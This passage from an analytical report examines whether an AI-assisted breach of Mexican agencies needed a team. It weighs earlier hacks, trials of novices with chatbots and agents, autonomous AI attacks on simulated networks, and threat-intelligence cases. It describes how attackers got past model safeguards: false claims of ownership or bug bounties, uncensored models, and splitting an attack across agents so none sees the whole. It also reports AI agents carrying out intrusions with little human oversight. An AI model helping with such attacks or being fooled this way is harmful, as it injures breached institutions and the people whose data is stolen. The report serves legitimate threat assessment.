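| Mexican defence ministry, 2022 | A collective of unknown size | Unknown | About 6 terabytes | Email software with known weaknesses |
| Chronus leak, 2026 | A group of unknown size | Unknown; may include years of old leaks | Reportedly 2.3 terabytes | Valid passwords; obsolete systems |
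| AI-assisted breach, 2025–26 | Probably one | About seven weeks | About 150 gigabytes | Known flaws; stolen passwords |

The AI-assisted breach is the smallest of the four by volume. Guacamaya took about 40 times as much data from a single ministry. But volume is a poor measure of difficulty, because it depends mostly on the type of file. A mail server can hold years of messages with scans and presentations attached, and an intruder who controls it can copy them all. A taxpayer's entry in a database may take up less space than this paragraph, even if the intruder has to get through several other machines to reach it.

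#### The Chronus leak

The Chronus case shows that totals can mislead. The 2.3 terabytes supposedly came from at least 25 institutions, but *Ciberataque filtró datos de instituciones federales, estatales y partidistas en México* (2026), a statement by the accounting and consulting firm Salles Sainz Grant Thornton, attributes 1.8 terabytes to one health-insurance register. That would leave about half a terabyte for all the other institutions together. The 2.3-terabyte figure comes from a private firm, Silikn, and Particle.news reports that the authorities did not corroborate it.

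Much of the material may not have been new either. According to Kiteworks' *Mexican Government Data Breach*, the federal digital agency said that the files appeared to be a compilation from earlier breaches. The agency had an interest in playing down the leak, but Rankiteo's *IMSS Bienestar and Mexican Government* also reports that Chronus often bundles old breaches under its own name to improve its reputation. One person or a team can publish a collection like that without breaking into 25 institutions.

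The leak is better evidence of how exposed the data was. Salles Sainz Grant Thornton notes that the digital agency admitted somebody had misused working usernames and passwords, which it then had to disable. Some of the systems were more than 20 years old. The firm also lists the tax authority among the affected institutions. If that is right, people with no known connection to the AI-assisted attacker were circulating the authority's data in the middle of his or her campaign.

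#### Hacking Team

The Hacking Team breach is the best counterexample to the idea that such work needs a team. Someone using the name Phineas Fisher claimed responsibility and published a guide to how they did it. Motherboard quotes the guide's conclusion that "with just 100 hours of work, one person" could undo years of a company's efforts.

Phineas Fisher's claim that one person did it may not be true. De Tomas Colatin writes in *The Hacking Team Hack (2015)* that investigations never established whether the attacker was one hacker or an organisation. De Tomas Colatin dates the attack to 22 May and its discovery to 5 July, so whoever did it had about six weeks. Phineas Fisher also had a political reason to say that one person had done it, since the guide was meant to show that the weak could take on the powerful.

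If the claim is true, that person was very skilled. Security Affairs reports that the hacker used a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Finding and exploiting a new flaw takes much more skill than using an old one. The hacker also hid a backdoor in a device's built-in software. The work after that was more ordinary. According to the trade magazine CIO, Phineas Fisher stole system administrators' passwords and mostly used tools meant for running networks. So a lone expert could probably get deep into a security company without AI, but the case doesn't show that a less skilled person could.

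At Phineas Fisher's pace of 100 hours per breach, nine breaches would take 900 hours. One person working 40 hours a week has 280 hours in seven weeks, so by this crude estimate, matching the Mexican campaign would have taken about three people of that ability. The real number could be lower, because many of the Mexican agencies were easier targets, or higher, because the tax authority's network was large and Phineas Fisher may have understated the time. Nobody knows how many hours the Mexican operator worked. Still, the estimate is closer to a small team than to the network of specialists that some commentators describe.

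#### Guacamaya

Guacamaya's campaign is the closest match to the Mexican breach in the number of governments involved. In September 2022 it released emails from military and police bodies in Chile, Mexico, Peru, Colombia and El Salvador. EFF reports that it got into most of them through the same set of flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server. Microsoft had published fixes in 2021, but the victims hadn't installed them. Before AI agents could help, Guacamaya was therefore already using old flaws against many government bodies, with little effort because the same attack worked repeatedly.

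The Mexican part of the leak was large enough to cause a political crisis. DW reports that President Andrés Manuel López Obrador confirmed the theft of the defence ministry's data, which included details of his heart condition, and said the hackers had taken advantage of a change in the military's computer systems. Particle.news reports that the defence secretary later blamed human error and said the emails had not been encrypted. The cause doesn't seem to have been a lack of spending, since Infobae's *Liberaron a mando militar detenido por hackeo de Guacamaya Leaks* cites the federal auditor's finding that the ministry spent at least 2,518 million pesos on cybersecurity controls between 2013 and 2019.

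Accounts differ on how skilled the hackers were. In The Record's *A Q&A with the hacktivists rocking Latin America*, the group answered a question about whether its members were skilled hackers with "Not yet, we are learning." In CyberScoop's *The politics and power of Latin American hacktivists Guacamaya*, it said, "Anyone can do what we have done." But López Obrador called them "very specialised people", according to Generación Universitaria's *Experto del ITESO dice que gobiernos no fortalecen su ciberseguridad*. Both had a motive for their version, since the group hoped to inspire imitators and López Obrador would rather have lost his army's emails to experts than to beginners. The unpatched servers make the group's version somewhat more plausible.

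Guacamaya does not show that one person could have done it. CyberScoop saw signs of several authors in the group's messages, and the group confirmed that it had many members. But it is unclear how many of them did any hacking, because the group also made videos, music and illustrations, and told The Record that it had room for people of every aptitude and profession. Two or three people, or even one, could have carried out the break-ins.

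Reading the stolen files clearly overwhelmed Guacamaya. By its own count, it had leaked more than 20 terabytes from all its attacks, and it told The Record that neither it nor any other group had time to review everything. It concentrated on hacking and left two outside websites to manage the files and pass them on to journalists. CyberScoop found that many reporters couldn't handle the files either. This is better evidence of the time AI can save than any vendor's estimate, because it comes from hackers who did the work without AI and ran out of time.

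The Mexican operator's need was slightly different from Guacamaya's, which was to find scandals in emails. GPT-4.1's reports helped the operator decide where to go next. Guacamaya had less need for such help, because someone who breaks into a mail server may already have what they came for. After breaking into a tax authority's website, an attacker still has to find the taxpayer database.

#### Whether large breaches needed teams

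Guacamaya reached many government bodies without AI, and Phineas Fisher got deep into one company's network. Neither case shows a single person doing both within seven weeks, as the Mexican operator seems to have done. So it's still possible that, without AI, the whole campaign would have needed several people to move that fast. The cases don't support the stronger claim that any one of the nine break-ins would have needed a team.

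Teams are known to have attacked governments. The ransomware gang Conti hit Costa Rica in April 2022, in a wave of attacks that disrupted public services and led the president to declare a national emergency. But Conti's success doesn't show that a smaller group would have failed, and in many other breaches nobody learns how many attackers there were.

Observers may also assume a large organisation was involved because the damage was large. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelLabs agreed, in the CyberScoop article, that most analysts and officials expect operations with major results to have links to states or criminal syndicates. If people assume that every big breach was the work of a team, they may have miscounted some lone attackers as teams, which would make teams seem more necessary than they were.

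## Whether other cases and experiments support the claim

Researchers can best test whether the Mexican breach is typical of what AI now allows by giving people of known skill the same hacking task with and without AI, since nobody can rerun Guacamaya's or Phineas Fisher's attacks with an AI agent to see what it would have added. One experiment of this kind was running while the breach took place.

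### Beginners with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, commissioned that experiment from RAND, an American non-profit research institute, to find out how much AI helps would-be attackers who aren't experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half could use leading AI models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. Some participants were novices, and others had a technical background.

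The tasks were Capture the Flag (CTF) challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a prepared system and proves it by finding a hidden piece of text. They involved working through networks, gaining control of operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The main test consisted of three attack chains, each a series of questions that led participants through a complete attack. Participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots, so the AI could explain a step or write code, but a person had to carry out each step.

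| Effect of having AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest attack chain | 18 percentage points more likely | 5 percentage points more likely |
| Speed, among those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody did, with or without AI | Almost nobody did, with or without AI |

The differences in the first two rows look large, but most of RAND's estimates were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain them. If novices and technical people were equally numerous, each comparison had only about 40 people per group, and a trial that small would often miss a real gap of 18 points. So the results are weak evidence that AI helped novices more than others, and they don't show that it failed to help. The speed figures may understate the benefit, because AI may have enabled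 some weaker participants to finish, and their slow times would have made the group with AI look slower on average.

Nearly everyone failed on the harder chains, and that result is more informative. With eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, neither novices nor people with some technical training could usually complete a complex attack. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues attribute this to some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue.

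Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. That is only about 16 people, but it suggests that the Mexican operator gained a lot by finding a hacking manual that worked across many sessions.

### The same exercises with an AI agent

RAND's findings changed completely within months. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, the agent the Mexican operator had used, with models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour, including those that almost no one in the trial had solved. The full set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only to deal with frozen processes.

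Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges, whatever their expertise. That is probably right, but they inferred it from the agent's performance and did not test it with novices. The operators were researchers who knew that every challenge had a solution. A beginner might have mistaken a frozen process for a dead end and given up, or interfered when the agent was doing well. In one case, a model also saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

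RAND's second study used newer models than the first and replaced a chatbot that could only advise with an agent that could run commands. The results can't separate the effects of these two changes, so they are hard to apply to Mexico. The operator there had such an agent, but Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models in the second study, was still new when the campaign was ending. For most of the campaign, the operator was probably using something weaker than what RAND tested in April, though much more useful than a chatbot.

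RAND's findings on old software flaws apply more directly. Script kiddies, attackers who can't write their own code, used to depend on exploits that more skilled people had written. Claude Code can now write and run exploits for them. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that novices will soon be able to break into many unpatched systems, if they can't already. Several of the Mexican agencies ran unpatched systems.

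### How exercises differ from real networks

An exercise always has a solution, and the player knows it, but a real intruder might spend a week on a server that has no way in. The player also knows what to look for, whereas the Mexican operator had to work out where each agency kept its data and whether it was worth taking.

Real networks may also have people defending them. AISI acknowledges that its cyber ranges, simulated networks on which it tests AI models, have lacked active defenders and defensive software. AISI also did not penalize models for setting off alerts. RAND notes that tests of attack alone leave out any help AI gives defenders.

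In other ways, a real campaign can be easier than an exercise. Someone stuck on a CTF challenge has to keep working on it, but an attacker can try another agency, as the Mexican operator did repeatedly. To breach nine organisations, they only needed nine of those they tried to be weak enough. The lack of defenders in exercises may not matter much for this case either, since none of the victims is known to have expelled the attacker.

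### Taking over a simulated company without help

AISI's tests involve no human operator, so they show how much of an attack a model can carry out alone. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A harder one, Zero Energy, follows many of the practices recommended by security experts. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design.

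| Model | Range | Completed the attack | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Never; averaged 16 of 32 steps | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts; averaged 22 steps | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours, $168 |

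The first row is the most relevant to the Mexican breach. Opus 4.6 was among the best models available when the campaign ended, and on average it got halfway through a small, poorly defended network by itself. The operator's corrections and manual break-ins therefore probably contributed something that models at the time could not. The comparison is rough, because the operator could choose easier targets than the network AISI built.

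By December 2026, the same reasoning no longer applied to the newest models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the harder network without human help, through routes the network's builders had not planted. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not previously seen on its ranges. This is much closer to what a team of specialists contributes than anything investigators have described in Mexico.

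AISI attached several caveats to the result. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the test doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the same models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Nobody knows how much longer the attack would have taken from the intended starting point. Real attackers sometimes get a head start too, for example by buying a stolen password, but they can't count on it.

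OpenAI's safeguards are the most important of these conditions, but attackers may be able to avoid them by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately without a company's permission. These models trailed the leading ones by six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests, and the gap had since narrowed. But AISI warns that open models may not match the latest jumps in ability as quickly.

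AI's hacking ability still has limits, despite Zero Energy. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, had GPT-6 Astra look for new flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest category, which Irregular calls elite.

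### Attackers with a similar reach

Several real campaigns resemble the Mexican one in some respects. Most of them are better evidence that AI saves labour than that it replaces skill.

The case with the widest reach came to light in February 2026. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reports that, according to Amazon's threat-intelligence analysts, a Russian-speaking actor used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate appliances in over 55 countries. These are firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a network. An attacker can repeat much the same steps on every device of the same make, as Guacamaya did with unpatched email servers. Getting into 600 firewalls therefore takes persistence and automation, but not necessarily the varied knowledge needed to find a taxpayer database inside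 a tax authority. This makes the case better evidence about how many victims one attacker can reach than about the need for specialists.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code for espionage. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, say that the group compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. The group connected Claude to existing open-source hacking tools and built software around the model so it could carry out the attack stage by stage. People intervened only at a few important moments.

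That is more autonomy than the Mexican operator gave Claude, judging by how often they typed new prompts. But a state-sponsored group presumably has skilled people, and somebody had to design the system that let Claude work alone. The case therefore supports the idea that AI can do much of a team's work, but not the idea that an amateur could have set up the system.

Gambit's later study of attacks on online retailers bears more directly on the claim about one person. The operator breached at least 27 companies in six days, at a cost of about $25 each and several times faster than in Mexico. The two paces are hard to compare, however, because a shop's website may be much easier to attack than a tax authority's network. The supposed beginner who broke into 14 companies with vague prompts is the best single case that AI can substitute for skill. If that description of the hacker is right, a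 person with little apparent skill can now breach many companies, at least poorly defended ones.

### What 832 banned accounts show

Anthropic can see attackers who never made the news. Its report *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic compared their activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20.

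Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI now does highly technical work for people who lack the skill to do it. The small difference suggests that beginners attempt much the same range of things as experts. But the count includes every technique an account used Claude for, whether or not it worked, so a beginner who fails at 16 techniques scores the same as an expert who succeeds at 16.

Anthropic's choice of accounts may also have narrowed the gap. It included only accounts with enough detail about their activities to classify. This probably excluded beginners banned after one clumsy request, so the unskilled users in the study may be the unusually persistent ones.

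Guru and colleagues also scored each account from 0 to 100 for risk, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the harm done or possible. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, which means differences in skill account for about 8% of its variation. The researchers describe the score as a measure of how concerning a case is, and it includes harm that never happened, so the low correlation is not strong evidence that skill matters little to an attack's success.

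Only 54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude for lateral movement. The operator behind the Mexican breach used it extensively for this, which was far from typical of how criminals used AI at the time. Two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to write malware, which an attacker can do before any contact with a victim's systems.

Attackers may be catching up. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. But Guru and colleagues also write that the most common techniques changed little, and the median account used 16 techniques in both periods. If many accounts were just below the medium-risk threshold, a modest shift could have pushed them over it. Guru and colleagues also accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The trend is probably real, but smaller than it looks from those percentages.

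### Skilled and unskilled attackers in their own words

Talos, Cisco's threat-research team, collected prompt logs and other files that attackers had left behind, and found that the attackers' skill largely determined what AI let them achieve. Unskilled attackers made malicious tools that worked to some extent, but had trouble improving or repairing them, while advanced attackers built systems that surprised Talos's researchers. This finding seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's and RAND's conclusions.

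The individual cases are more mixed than that summary. Here are four of them, with the ratings Talos gave.

| Operator | What the AI did | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Little understanding of programming; wanted to flood websites with traffic | Wrote the attack software | Basic tool worked, but fixing it meant arguing with the model again and again |
| Intermediate to advanced at bulk email; novice to intermediate developer | Built and ran a mass-mailing system | Could handle tens of millions of records, but an email-authentication feature never worked in the recorded period |
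| Intermediate intruder; novice to intermediate developer | Helped turn published research into an automated system for stealing passwords and keys | Files from 54 targets, out of a list of 9,180; some features didn't work as advertised |
| Junior to intermediate security tester; weaker developer | Ran over 500 commands and wrote tools | About 1.9 million passwords tried in one test, with no successful login |

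Three of these four people knew one trade reasonably well and programming less well. AI made up for their weaker programming, and they knew from their trade what to ask for. The bulk emailer noticed when the delivery figures were implausible and made the AI investigate, whereas a person who knew nothing about email might have believed them. Much of the recorded work after that consisted of the AI repairing problems it had caused earlier.

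This also fairly describes the Mexican operator, who knew what identity data was worth stealing and had Claude write the code. The password thief prepared in a similar way, approving 121 kinds of command in advance. Talos's cases suggest that attackers who get useful results from AI tend to be like the Mexican operator, neither experts at everything nor complete beginners.

Another case comes much closer to replacing a team. Hephaestus, a hacking framework that Talos found, divides an attack among more than a dozen AI agents with separate roles, including a scout and specialists in particular kinds of system. It can go from finding a victim to securing lasting access without human action. Its operators compromised a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found almost no sign that a model objected. Because each agent was given only a small part of the job, none received a request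 that looked like a whole attack.

Safeguards were weak in most of the other cases too. Attackers often got what they wanted by claiming to own the system or to be taking part in a bug bounty, much as the Mexican operator did. When a model refused, one attacker switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. So an attacker's skill at persuading models mattered less to the outcome than their ability to judge the results.

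### Whether Talos and RAND disagree

Talos says skill matters a great deal, while RAND says people with no skill can now solve hard hacking challenges. Both can be right because they measured different things.

A CTF challenge ends once the hidden text is found, so an expert can't do any better than a novice whose agent finds it. Talos studied open-ended projects, where a skilled person can keep finding ways to improve the tool, reach more victims or make more money. AI can therefore help a beginner match an expert on a fixed task and still leave that beginner far behind on an open-ended one.

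Talos also has no record of what people would have done without AI. The experts would have been ahead anyway. If AI takes a beginner from no tool to a crude one, and an expert from a good tool to an excellent one, the expert still has the better tool, but AI may have made a bigger difference to the beginner. Talos's evidence is therefore good for judging how well different attackers do with AI, but weaker for judging how much of their success is due to AI. Talos judged people's skill largely from the same files that showed how well they did, which makes the comparison somewhat circular.

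Hacking competitions offer a better comparison because some teams take part without AI. Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, ran one in November 2025 with 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams. Its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* found that AI made elite teams 4.1 times faster, compared with 1.4 times across all teams. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports weaker results for less skilled teams. The benchmark report also found a solve rate 3.2 times higher with AI, but the improvement was 70% among teams that completed a challenge. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that did may have been more motivated or better prepared.

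*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) helps explain why experts might gain more from AI. Many competitors planned to work alongside the AI but handed it whole tasks under time pressure. How well this worked depended strongly on their expertise. Experts gave the AI detailed technical instructions, while novices wrote poor prompts that led to errors and failed tasks.

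That explanation may already be going out of date. The prompts in RAND's April test showed about as little expertise as a novice's, and the agent still solved everything. As models improve, a good prompt probably matters less for a well-defined task. It is less clear that models are now good at deciding which task is worth doing.

This evidence applies differently to two parts of the Mexican campaign. Breaking into one unpatched server is a lot like a CTF challenge, and a novice with an agent from April 2026 could probably have managed some of those break-ins. Turning access to nine organisations into hundreds of millions of records and a working supply of forged tax certificates was open-ended, and Talos's finding is the better guide to that part. None of this shows how skilled this particular operator was.

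### Why the known cases mislead

Almost every real attacker discussed so far became known through a mistake or through an AI company's monitoring. Talos acknowledges relying on such mistakes, writing that "actors make mistakes and chatbots leave artifacts". This biases the evidence in ways that more cases found by the same means can't correct.

Suppose that 100 skilled and 100 unskilled attackers use AI, and that 5 of the skilled and 20 of the unskilled leave their logs where researchers can find them. Four-fifths of the 25 attackers the researchers see will be unskilled, although unskilled attackers make up only half of the total. The researchers may well conclude, wrongly, that AI has mainly empowered amateurs. If there were twice as many attackers of each kind, the researchers would see 50 of them, but four-fifths would still be unskilled.

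Monitoring by AI companies also misses some attackers. Anthropic can ban only people who use Claude, and it can't see attackers who run open models on their own computers. If careful criminals prefer private models, few of them will appear in Anthropic's figures or in the logs that Gambit and Talos find.

Security companies also have little reason to write about failed attacks, though Talos and Anthropic deserve credit for including failures and half-finished projects.

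RAND's trial avoids these problems because it recruited its participants before anybody knew how they would do. That is a good reason to give it more weight than its modest size suggests. But the trial doesn't show what criminals are doing. The best source for that is the organisations they attack.

### What victims reported in autumn 2026

Britain's NCSC hears from victims, so its evidence doesn't depend on attackers exposing their logs. On 24 November 2026, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The NCSC also said that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker couldn't already obtain. The AI systems were quicker and more thorough than people working without them, and cheap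 to run in large numbers. Good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

This is close to what happened in Mexico, where an attacker working unusually fast exploited old flaws in weakly defended systems. It is the best evidence that the Mexican breach was an early example of a common pattern. It mostly supports the labour-saving version of the claim, because the attackers used familiar methods faster.

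Some of the rise may come from existing criminals switching to AI, which would increase AI-assisted attacks without adding new attackers. The timing is also a little uncertain. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), published three weeks earlier, reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The two statements are about different things, but the agency was evidently still working out how much had changed.

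The NCSC traced the attacks behind the autumn rise to ready-made frameworks, programs originally meant for security testing that direct AI agents through an intrusion. The Mexican operator had to build a system of notes, approved commands and reports from a second model, whereas someone who downloads a framework gets much of that organisation with it. Frameworks could therefore lower the skill needed even if the attacks themselves contain nothing new, just as published exploits once let people use flaws they didn't understand.

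These attacks were also noisy, which made them easier to detect. The victims' reports may therefore have their own bias towards clumsy attackers. The NCSC warns that future frameworks could be stealthier.

A week later, the agency took a different tone in its response to the Zero Energy result, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). The tone changed because the November warning described criminals using cheap open models and illegally resold access, while the December one concerned OpenAI's best models with their safeguards removed. How long the November description stays accurate will depend largely on how long it takes criminals to get models that good.
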